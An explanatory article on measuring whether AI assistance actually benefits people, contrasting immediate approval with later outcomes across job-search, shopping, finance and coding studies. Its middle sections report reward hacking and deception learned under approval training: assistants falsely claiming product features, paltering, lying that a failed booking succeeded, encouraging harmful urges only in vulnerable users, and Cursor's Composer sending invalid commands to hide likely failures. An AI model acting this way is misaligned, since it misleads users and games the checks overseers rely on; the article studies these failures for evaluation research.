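# Outcome Measures for the Realized Benefit of AI Assistance

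## What realized benefit means and what a measure of it must do

Outcome measures for AI assistance are recorded quantities, such as exam marks, employment records or answers to a later survey, that researchers use to judge whether an assistant's help did people good. The evidence developers collect most easily is immediate approval, which is a rating, thumbs-up or stated preference that the user gives during the conversation or right after it. Approval shows that the user liked the help. Realized benefit is how much better off people are than they would have been without the help, and nobody can know that on the day they receive it. Most of these assistants are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from very large amounts of text, but the problem is older than chatbots, and one of the clearest cases comes from a website.

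### A job-search coach that its users liked

The non-profit Bayes Impact launched Bob Emploi, a free French job-search site, in 2016. The site combined job seekers' answers about themselves with data from the national employment agency, Pôle emploi. It then estimated their chances of finding work and gave them a ranked list of things to do, such as looking in neighboring towns or rewriting a résumé that drew few interviews. According to *Bob Emploi*, a profile by the British charity RSA, 89% of users called the advice useful or very useful, and 43% of those who found a job considered Bob crucial to finding it.

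Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2022) tested the site much more rigorously in *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* They randomly divided 212,277 job seekers into two groups and sent one an invitation to an information session and three emails about Bob. About 27% of the invited group attended a session or opened an account, against 0.2% of the other group. Over the next 18 months the two groups fared the same. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points in the share of people who found any work, and a reduction of more than two days in time unemployed. Bayes Impact's chief executive had announced that the site could cut unemployment by up to 10%.

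The case involves four easily confused things: approval, following advice, decision quality and benefit. Approval was high, but following the advice was rarer. People in the invited group were 1.7 percentage points more likely to say that they used their personal contacts and 1 point more likely to follow up with employers after applying, and they searched for no more hours a week than anyone else. Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the person could know when making it, whatever happened next. A job seeker who widens the search because local vacancies are scarce has decided well, even if the new employer goes bankrupt in a month. The trial did not assess decision quality, but it did check one input to it, people's expectations about how long finding work would take. About 69% of the uninvited group took longer than they had expected, and Bob's estimate of people's chances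 did not reduce that overoptimism. Benefit is the difference that the site made to how people ended up, and the trial found no benefit for employment.

The 43% figure does not fit the other figures. People who credited Bob with their job were guessing at what would have happened without it. If the site had been decisive for anything close to that share, employment would have risen far more than is consistent with the trial's results. The comparison is rough because most users in the charity's figures came to the site by themselves, while the trial's participants were invited. Still, the gap is hard to explain unless many users credited Bob with jobs they would have found anyway.

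Automated job advice can work. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026), in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, added suggested occupations directly to the searches of long-term unemployed people and found large positive effects on earnings and on finding a stable job. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), on a later experiment with the French agency, reports better reemployment after a motivational program aimed at pessimistic job seekers. *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the Bob study, suggests that coaching may need to come with specific job recommendations. A rating of 89% would have been compatible with any of these results, so it does little to distinguish them.

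### Approval as a training target

The matter is more pressing for chatbots because developers use approval to build them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same request or rate a single one. Developers fit a second program, the reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer, then adjust the assistant so that its replies earn higher predicted scores. Some developers take feedback directly from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the heart emoji that users attach to replies. Few replies receive hearts, but a large product collects enough of them to train on. Hearts are also easy to interpret and correlate with users coming back.

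Such signals reflect the habits of the people who give them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training conversational characters in a live product, reports that users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and to press it at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scores a long answer above a useful clarifying question. The team judged such models unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies.

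When training has pushed up an assistant's approval ratings, a higher rating may mean that the assistant helps more or that it has become better at winning approval. Evaluators need a measure that was not used in training to tell which.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) define alignment myopia as a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They argue that current training assumes that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them and society over time. They examine four areas of life where this assumption may fail: thinking, relationships, emotional life, and the sense of self and agency. In each, the gain is immediate and easy to rate, while the harm builds up slowly. One of their examples is a year-long study of cancer specialists who were more productive with AI early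 on but gradually lost expertise.

Denton and colleagues synthesize other people's research, and the support is uneven. Longitudinal studies support some of the damage they describe, but some of the effects on whole societies are, as they acknowledge, speculation. They do not hold training solely responsible, nor do they want developers to discard short-term usefulness, which often agrees with long-term good. They do show that the assumption needs checking, and that waiting longer before measuring is not enough to check it. Recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video sites, moved from counting clicks to optimizing "long-term value", but the platforms mostly measured that value by whether users stayed. Denton and colleagues also concede that what people want may conflict with what is good for them, and that standards of a good life vary. Any replacement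 for approval will face this difficulty, so whoever defines the measure has to state whose welfare it covers, over what period and by which values.

### Three accounts of being better off

"Better off" has at least three meanings in philosophy, and each favors different measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry explains them and the standard objections to them.

Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. A hedonist would naturally measure benefit by asking people how they feel, for instance in daily questionnaires. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experience they valued, such as writing a great novel, while they lay plugged in without knowing it. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Similarly,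 a user whom a chatbot has convinced that a weak manuscript is brilliant may feel wonderful for months, and an evaluator relying on mood questionnaires would count those months as a benefit.

On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Economists adopted this idea because choices reveal preferences and money can measure them. Ill-informed or manufactured desires are a problem for these theories. Derek Parfit imagined a freely available drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. If well-being were a running total of satisfied desires, the addict would be doing well. Measuring benefit by counting daily visits to an assistant risks the same error. Defenders respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed.

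*AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026), a registered trial now under way with about 4,000 young job seekers, uses a workable version of that repair. One of its main outcomes is the value of the job each person ends up in, scored by the preferences that person stated before any guidance began, so an adviser gains nothing on this measure by persuading people to want something else.

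According to objective list theories, the remaining family, certain goods, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life better for reasons beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Measures that fit this view include test results, health and employment, and composite lists such as the psychologist Martin Seligman's, which consists of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Critics call such lists élitist because someone other than the person whose life is being judged decides what belongs on them. Defenders commonly respond by adding autonomy to the list, or by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

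Survey questions about life satisfaction don't fit neatly into any of these. Researchers often treat the answers as a measure of happiness, but respondents are also judging whether their life as a whole matches what they want from it.

Bob Emploi does badly on most of this. Invited job seekers felt somewhat more supported but slightly less motivated, and they reported no higher well-being. Employment, an obvious candidate for an objective list, did not change. The employment records covered whether people worked, for how long, and whether the contract ran beyond six months, but not whether they wanted the work, which a desire theorist would ask about. When measures from different accounts agree, as they largely do here, evaluators don't have to decide which account is right. They would still need a way to weigh the measures if they conflicted.

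### Construct validity

After choosing an account of benefit, one still has to turn it into a number. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a method from the social sciences for doing this in stages. One starts with a broad idea ("better off"), narrows it to an explicit definition ("had paid work at some point within 18 months"), builds an instrument that applies the definition (a rule for reading the agency's files), and then takes measurements. Separating these stages lets a critic object to the definition without disputing the arithmetic, or the other way round. They complain that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad idea to the instrument.

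Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to capture. Benefit has no directly observable true value to check against, so a case for validity needs several kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement with other validated measures of the same or a similar thing. Discriminant evidence is a lack of close agreement with measures of different things. Wallach and colleagues cite mathematics benchmarks as a failure of discriminant validity because some scores correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should be unrelated to reasoning skill.

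The Bob trial offers an example of each. Among people who answered its survey, the site had almost no effect on employment in either their own reports or the agency's records, so two separate measures converged. Feeling supported went up while employment stayed flat, so a researcher who had used felt support as a stand-in for finding work would have wrongly reported a success.

Agreement between measures is easy to misread when they share a flaw. *CharacterFlywheel* found that predicted thumbs-ups, predicted willingness to continue the chat and its preference model's scores all correlated highly. That is decent evidence that all three track approval. It doesn't link approval to benefit, because none of the three measures benefit. A measure that is valid for job advice also needs to be checked again before anyone applies it to medical questions or grief.

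### The comparison group

Even a perfectly valid record of who found work would not show what Bob did, because most job seekers find work eventually. For any one person, write Y(1) for how things turn out with the help and Y(0) for how they would have turned out without it. The benefit to that person is

Y(1) − Y(0)

and nobody ever observes both terms. A comparison group, similar people who got no help or different help, supplies an estimate of the missing one. Random assignment is the surest way to make the groups similar, and the difference between their average outcomes then estimates the average benefit.

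The Bob trial randomly assigned invitations, and most invited people ignored them, so the 0.4-point limit applies to the invited group as a whole. If the invitation changed nothing for those who ignored it, dividing by the 27-point difference in take-up gives a limit of about 1.5 points for the people the invitation drew in. The same calculation gives them a limit of about a week of unemployment. The result is somewhat less discouraging for actual users than the headline numbers suggest, but still very far from 43%.

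Without random assignment, users differ from non-users before the help begins. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues. The assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the outcomes, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. Heavy use may have hurt them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations because the researchers did not randomize how much participants used the chatbot.

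The choice of comparison also determines which question a study answers. Baier assigns people to an AI guide, a human mentor, both, or neither. The AI may look valuable compared with no guidance, but it may look like an inexpensive substitute or a poor one compared with a mentor.

### Five questions for any measure

The value of an outcome measure depends on whether it captures benefit, whether the assistant can sway it, how much it costs, how long it takes, and whom it leaves out. Showing that it captures benefit requires construct validity and a comparison group. The other criteria are more practical, and a measure that does well on one criterion often does badly on another.

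Assistant influence is any way the assistant changes a measure without changing the benefit that measure stands for. A warm sign-off that earns a thumbs-up is a simple example. Persuasion is a subtler one, which Baier's design tries to detect. If guidance works by informing people, they should end up in better-matched jobs and stay in them, whereas if it works by persuading them, they will act on the advice at first but later regret it more and persist less. A measure taken in the first weeks would not distinguish between the two.

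Outcome measures that need more resources also tend to take longer. A rating takes a second, whereas Ben Dhia and colleagues needed 254 local agencies, a survey six months after the intervention and a year and a half of records. Modest benefits are also hard to detect in small samples. With 4,000 people, Baier expects to detect an overall effect of guidance of about a tenth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of the outcome between people). Denton and colleagues note that by the time such evidence arrives, developers have usually finished the model it concerns.

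Researchers can shorten the wait in two ways. One is to use a surrogate, an early measure thought to predict a later one. The Kenyan trial, for example, will use results at six to nine months to project earnings and job quality at four years. The other is to ask people for a forecast. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six replies to a person seeking advice, once by what that person would most want to hear and once by what would help in the longer run. Asking what would help in the longer run is better than asking for a thumbs-up, but the answer is still what the paper calls a foresight rating, a judgment made before anyone has seen the consequences.

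Every measure also leaves some people out. Only 22% of the Bob sample answered the survey, and those who did were older, better educated and much more likely to have taken up the offer, so an average of their opinions overrepresents people who were keen on it. Other people are affected by an assistant they never use. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses an assistant to write clinical notes that affect the patient. Job advice can also affect people who don't receive it. If a coached applicant takes a vacancy that an uncoached one would have filled, a trial that includes both will count the uncoached applicant's loss as further evidence that the coaching worked.

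## How an assistant can distort the measure that judges it: theory and simulation

Users of Bob Emploi overrated the site even though nobody had trained it to earn high ratings. Developers do train chatbots this way, and *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; later in the Findings of ACL 2026) gives a formal account of how such training can go wrong and tests it in a simulated shop. The paper starts from the fact that most advice helps people later, through what they do with it. Someone who rates advice immediately is therefore predicting how much it will help, and much of the information behind that prediction has just come from the assistant.

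### Foresight value and hindsight value

Their model splits time in two. Until time k the person talks with the assistant. After that the person acts alone, and consequences follow for N more steps. At each step t the world is in some state s, the person takes an action a, and they receive a reward r that depends on their preferences, θ. The utility of the advice is a discounted sum of those rewards:

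U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), for t from k to k + N

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Let z stand for the person's state of mind when the conversation ends, including what they now believe. If the true state of the world were known, one could work out the utility to expect from there, EU(s, z; θ). The person doesn't know the true state, so they average over their beliefs, b:

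foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z; θ)

The assistant's words shape z, which affects this formula in two ways. It affects what the person will do next, which is how advice is supposed to work. It also affects how likely each state of the world seems to them. An assistant can therefore raise the foresight value by leading the person to a better action or by making the world look better than it is. Hindsight value replaces the person's beliefs with a separate model of the world, P, which never sees the conversation:

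hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s, z; θ)

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only set in the shop that might have it has a 10% chance of doing so. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the assistant admits that the resolution is unknown, the shopper leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it promises 8K and the shopper becomes 95% sure, the purchase has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, based on the shopper's belief, but a hindsight value of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, based on the actual 10% chance. Training on foresight therefore rewards the assistant for the false promise, whereas training on hindsight penalizes it.

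Mistakes in the world model do not restore the incentive to mislead, because nothing the assistant tells the shopper will change those mistakes. But a world model that consistently overrated televisions would still reward bad recommendations.

The argument also assumes that θ stays fixed, that the assistant plays no part after time k, that the evaluator sees the consequences that matter, and that N is large enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps misstates the difference between two assistants by at most γᴺ⁺¹R/(1 − γ), where R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step. With R = 2, N = 50 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most about 0.09, when the largest possible difference is 20. With γ = 0.99, the error could be as large as about 120, when the largest possible difference is 200. Fifty steps of hindsight are therefore enough for a person who cares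 mainly about the near future, but they guarantee very little when long-term consequences matter, as in a choice of career.

### Scoring a purchase

In the simulated shop, a customer chooses among three products, each with a price and eight features. The assistant sees the feature list, which may leave some entries unspecified, while the customer sees at most the prices. The customer has one absolute requirement and wants the cheapest item that meets it. Utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy something unsuitable. If they buy a suitable item, utility is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price they paid. For example, if the cheapest suitable item costs $400 and the customer pays $500 for another, utility is 400/500 = 0.8.

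The score reflects some value judgments. An assistant that leads half its customers to the perfect item and the other half to a useless one averages 0, the same as an assistant that talks everyone out of buying. A customer who buys nothing scores 0 whether or not the shop had what they needed. Researchers who considered a bad purchase less serious would get different averages from the same transactions.

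### What training on ratings did

Language models played every part in the simulation, with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta, as the assistants and the larger Llama-3.1-70B as the customer, evaluator and world model. Under immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared two assistants' service right after the conversations. Under what the paper calls partial hindsight, the customer learned whether the item they had bought met their requirement before comparing them.

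Liang and colleagues tried two training methods on Llama-2-7B. With PPO, which keeps scoring new replies from the model, immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 4.9 out of 5. Average utility was −0.71, so most customers were buying things they couldn't use. Partial hindsight produced a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, immediate feedback was less harmful, with a utility of −0.51. Replacing the large world model with the assistant's own small one lowered utility under PPO with partial hindsight only to 0.12, which supports the claim that a rough world model is enough. Simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

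Better wording of the rating question would probably not have helped. The instructions already reserved the top rating for clear, accurate and highly helpful information, but customers could not check accuracy, so a false statement made confidently could still get the top rating.

Hindsight training also had failures. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had two, at $950 and $770, but the assistant said only the $950 model qualified, and the customer bought it. The utility score is 770/950, or 0.81. A hindsight rating would not have reflected the loss, because the customer would learn only that the racks were adjustable.

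*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, examined what approval-trained assistants told people in the same shop. When the assistant had no information about a feature, the share of replies claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When it had information that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The models' own probability estimates suggested that they still largely tracked the facts but no longer based their claims on them. After training, the most harmful tactic was paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, so checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch it. Its association with lost utility nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 points.

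### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then replaced the simulated customers with 200 people recruited online. Each received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their item was suitable. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. A return counted as regret. Half the participants used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on partial hindsight.

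| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share returning the item) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differ by about 0.05 standard deviations, far too little to detect with 100 people in each group. The hindsight ratings and the utility scores each differ by about 0.8, a large effect. An evaluator who had only the immediate ratings would have judged the two assistants equally good.

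The study also tested whether immediate ratings correlated with utility within each group. They did for the hindsight-trained assistant, but the study detected no correlation for the other one. The construct validity of the same question, put to the same kind of people, thus depended on the assistant's training. A company that validates its ratings on one model can't assume they remain valid for the next, especially if it trained the next model on those ratings.

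The study had 200 participants but only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbot's replies were written in advance, so the results depend heavily on those ten sets of replies.

### What an invented shop cannot show

The researchers could calculate utility exactly in the simulated shop because they invented the products, assigned the requirements and decided how bad a bad purchase was. Nobody can do that for a person choosing a treatment or a career, who may not be able to say what they require. The participants also had little at stake, since they received $1.10 for about five minutes of work and lost nothing by returning an imaginary television. Real buyers may keep a disappointing purchase to avoid the trouble of returning it, or may come to like it, and regret scales have to deal with both. Participants also learned the truth about the product immediately, whereas real consequences emerge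 slowly and depend partly on luck.

The study also didn't include anyone shopping without an assistant. Zero on the utility scale means buying nothing, which may be better or worse than how people would have done alone. The study therefore shows which assistant was better, but not whether either produced a realized benefit.

Another problem with the training results is that the customers were simulated. Liang and colleagues checked them against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the human majority every time, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. This agreement may not hold in less tidy settings. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers.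 On a 100-point index of resemblance to real customers, the best simulation scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Simulated customers gave all their information up front, seldom pushed back after mistakes and rated the service too favorably. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that developers still rely on role-playing models of this kind to train assistants.

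Because the simulated customers are trusting, the simulation may make it too easy for an assistant to profit from misleading them. The 200-person study suggests that people can be misled too, but it doesn't show how often that happens outside the shop.

### Beliefs and choices

The shop was designed around one way an assistant can influence ratings, by changing what people believe when they rate. An assistant can also affect people's choices, the standards and preferences they judge by, what they remember, who stays to answer, and what the records contain.

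In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found the belief route among evaluators who were paid more for judging a model's output correctly. After RLHF training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in three set-ups, while correctness hardly changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24 points for questions about long passages and by 18 points for programs. Evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests, and the trained model produced faulty programs that passed them. They had only three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, so more time might have narrowed the gap between approval and correctness.

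Training on preferences doesn't have to produce this result. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring replies. Developers could check for this condition before training.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how an assistant can influence the user's choice itself. They trained small models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set-up, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance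 by raising doubts about the weather in New York. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and discouraged the trip instead. A rating collected after the travel date would expose the lie but could miss the discouragement, because a user who decides not to travel never discovers that the booking is missing. Similarly, people in the 200-person study who bought nothing never learned what they had missed.

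Feedback given after users have acted can also come too early to reflect the harm. In another set-up, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, but many harmful choices do feel good at first.

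Their most worrying result for evaluators is that, in therapy-like conversations, the assistant learned to encourage harmful urges only in users whose background suggested that they would reward it, even when such users were 2% of the total. If each of these users ended up a full standard deviation worse off, the overall average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect that Baier expects to detect with 4,000 people in Kenya. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference either. An evaluator would have to examine vulnerable users separately, which requires knowing who they are.

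Those users were simulated, but a milder version of the problem soon appeared in a product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new reward and other changes had probably weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a small trial had liked it, and the company gave more weight to their approval.

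### Standards and preferences

Judging an assistant in hindsight can correct for false beliefs because people can eventually find out the truth. But if an assistant changes what somebody wants, they may never feel misled. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's preferences, θ, change over time, partly in response to the assistant. The same event can then score differently depending on which of the person's preferences, past or present, are used to judge it.

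Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 by his present standards, but it also makes him like them, so each later exposure scores +100. An assistant that maximizes the total of these scores will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. If only his final judgment counts, one step is enough, because the converted man approves of the first exposure too. Carroll and colleagues write that final judgments give an assistant "carte blanche" for influence. The hindsight argument avoided this problem only by assuming that θ stays fixed.

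They compare eight rules for deciding whose standards should count. Each has a rough counterpart among the ways of evaluating an assistant.

| Standards that count | Similar evaluation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Daily satisfaction reports | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those held at the end | A later hindsight rating | Rewards changing people's standards |
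| Those held at the start | Scoring results by goals stated beforehand | Locks in old goals, including bad ones |
| Those people would have developed without the assistant | Scoring by a comparison group's standards | Gives up on improving people's standards |
| Those held at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Daily reports, accepted only if standards match the comparison group's | May rule out almost all help |
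| Those held now, ignoring the future | A thumbs-up for each reply | Still rewards clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | An expert's scoring guide | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set the person might come to hold | Requiring that no standard rate the help as worse than none | Often only doing nothing passes |

Baier's Kenyan trial follows the third rule because it recorded preferences in advance. That rule would give too little credit to an adviser who introduced a young woman to an occupation she had never considered and came to value for good reasons. Teaching and manipulation can look identical in the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues show that the influence can seem welcome when the same numbers are used to describe a different situation, so an evaluator also has to consider how the person's preferences changed.

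Measuring results over a longer period has mixed effects. Clickbait helps a site at first and then erodes its users' trust, which only a long study would show. But an assistant trained on long-term results has more time to change people's preferences and receive the higher ratings that follow.

Building on this analysis, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that counting satisfied preferences cannot distinguish an assistant that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that personalized assistants try to satisfy the preferences they currently infer and so fail to allow for users who change. A randomized trial can detect preference changes caused by the assistant by asking both groups about their preferences before and after, but it cannot show whether those changes were good.

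### Memory, missing answers and records

A hindsight rating also depends on what people remember wanting and being told. In Liang and colleagues' model, the assistant stops talking to the user before the consequences arrive. An assistant that someone consults every day can still talk to them after a new television disappoints them, and it could remind them how little the television cost or suggest that resolution never mattered much. The shop experiments did not test this. Evaluators can guard against it by recording people's aims in advance and asking about results outside the chat. Stored notes about a user carry a different risk, because they can give the assistant personal details that let it target vulnerable people. OpenAI found that stored memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

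Missing answers can raise a score even when no one is better off. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied and 30 of the other 40 leave before the survey. Satisfaction among the remaining users is 60 out of 70, or 86%. An evaluator who knows that 30 people are missing can say only that the true figure lies between 60% and 90%.

Training can teach a model to exploit such gaps. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its Composer model on real users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the team at first discarded cases in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. The team fixed this by scoring invalid commands as failures.

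Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it didn't write. The thumbs-up data in *CharacterFlywheel* had the opposite bias. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when training on real users than in simulations. The engineers noticed Composer's behavior because they were also monitoring how often it edited code. Judging by the reward alone, they would have thought the model was doing well.

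Records don't depend on anybody's opinion, but an assistant may have written them. Cursor measures success partly by how often the model's edits remain in the user's code, and a faulty edit can remain because nobody has noticed the fault. Similarly, if an assistant that drafts medical notes describes symptoms more mildly than a doctor would, patients will look healthier in a study based on those notes even though nobody's health has changed. Payroll data that an employer files independently are much harder for the assistant to distort this way.

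## Experiments scored against a known answer: objective task success

Experiments on objective task success score people's work against an answer that researchers settled before the conversation began. The assistant cannot change that answer, though it may sway ratings and even records. Researchers randomly assign people to get help or no help, give everyone a task with a checkable result, and compare the scores. They also ask how useful or trustworthy the help seemed. Comparing these ratings with the scores shows whether people could tell how much the assistant helped them.

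### Two funds, one always better

In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, the right answer follows from arithmetic. Participants received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, worth £1 per 400 units at the end. They first decided how much of it, x, to put into an index fund every period. Then they chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B took 6 units and 3%. If G is what one unit invested every period grows to by the end, the fund pays

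A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × G

B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × G

G is the same for both providers, so the better one pays more however the index performs. A is better below about 67 units, and B is better above that. With x = 50, for example, A pays 43.68G and B pays 42.68G. Researchers can therefore mark the choice right or wrong without knowing how the participant feels about risk.

Some participants chose alone. Others consulted a chatbot that had been instructed, without their knowledge, to promote one randomly selected provider. In another version, the chatbot belonged to the participant's bank, and participants knew the bank might profit from their choice.

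| Advice | Chose the better provider | Satisfaction with the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | – |
| Chatbot promoting the better provider | 87% | 4.08 |
| Chatbot promoting the worse provider | 34% | 3.75 |
| Bank's chatbot promoting the better provider | 90% | 3.98 |
| Bank's chatbot promoting the worse provider | 35% | 3.76 |

Satisfaction was a third of a point lower when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse provider, a statistically significant difference, and Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could trigger an audit. But people who received harmful advice were still satisfied on average. Satisfaction would also be a poor way to choose between advisers. In another part of the experiment, participants got advice from other people, who earned a commission for promoting one provider. These human advisers received an average rating of 3.55, lower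 than the chatbot that promoted the worse provider, although nearly two-thirds of the people they advised chose correctly.

Competence only partly protected participants from bad advice. Among those who had invested enough for B to be the better choice, 88% chose B unaided, but only 48% did so when the neutral chatbot promoted A.

The experiment was quick and cheap, with a median time of 14 minutes and average pay of £4.46. The stakes were also low, since choosing the wrong provider meant an expected loss of about 6 pence for someone who invested everything. People might examine advice about their actual savings more carefully.

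### Wrong advice and confident answers

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, asking about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Greubel and colleagues varied whether the advice was good, but Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it could not count as sensible delegation. Participants could always decline to answer.

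When no money depended on the answers, people without the chatbot got 27.5% right and people with it got 9.2%. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it. The chatbot group attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out.

The same experiment paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining to answer. Payment made people with the chatbot consult it slightly less often, and their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17%. People without the chatbot got 33% right under the same payments. In a later experiment the advice appeared automatically, and people still almost stopped declining to answer.

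The percentage of right answers counts "I don't know" the same as a confident mistake, while the payment rule distinguishes them. Judging by the averages, paid participants without the chatbot lost about 8 cents over the six questions, and those with it lost about 38 cents. Evaluators of medical or legal help need this kind of score, because a wrong answer there can do much more damage than declining to answer.

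Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions to make the chatbot fail, so their results don't show how often AI advice is wrong. Several stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Confidence in one's own answer is also different from approval of the assistant, but the finding matters for approval because people who wrongly believe they did well have little reason to complain about the help.

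### Developers who thought they were faster

Film trivia is a long way from anybody's job. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested AI on real work. Their employer, METR, is a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 jobs that needed doing in large public software projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. After they had listed a job, a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools for it. The outcome was the change in completion time:

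S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Using AI increased the developers' time by 19%, so a job that would have taken two hours took about 2 hours 23 minutes. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

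The developers reported their own completion times, so the same people supplied both the measured result and the mistaken belief. Reporting how long a job took is fairly easy, but estimating how much time AI saved requires guessing how long the same job would have taken without it. Bob Emploi's users made a similar guess.

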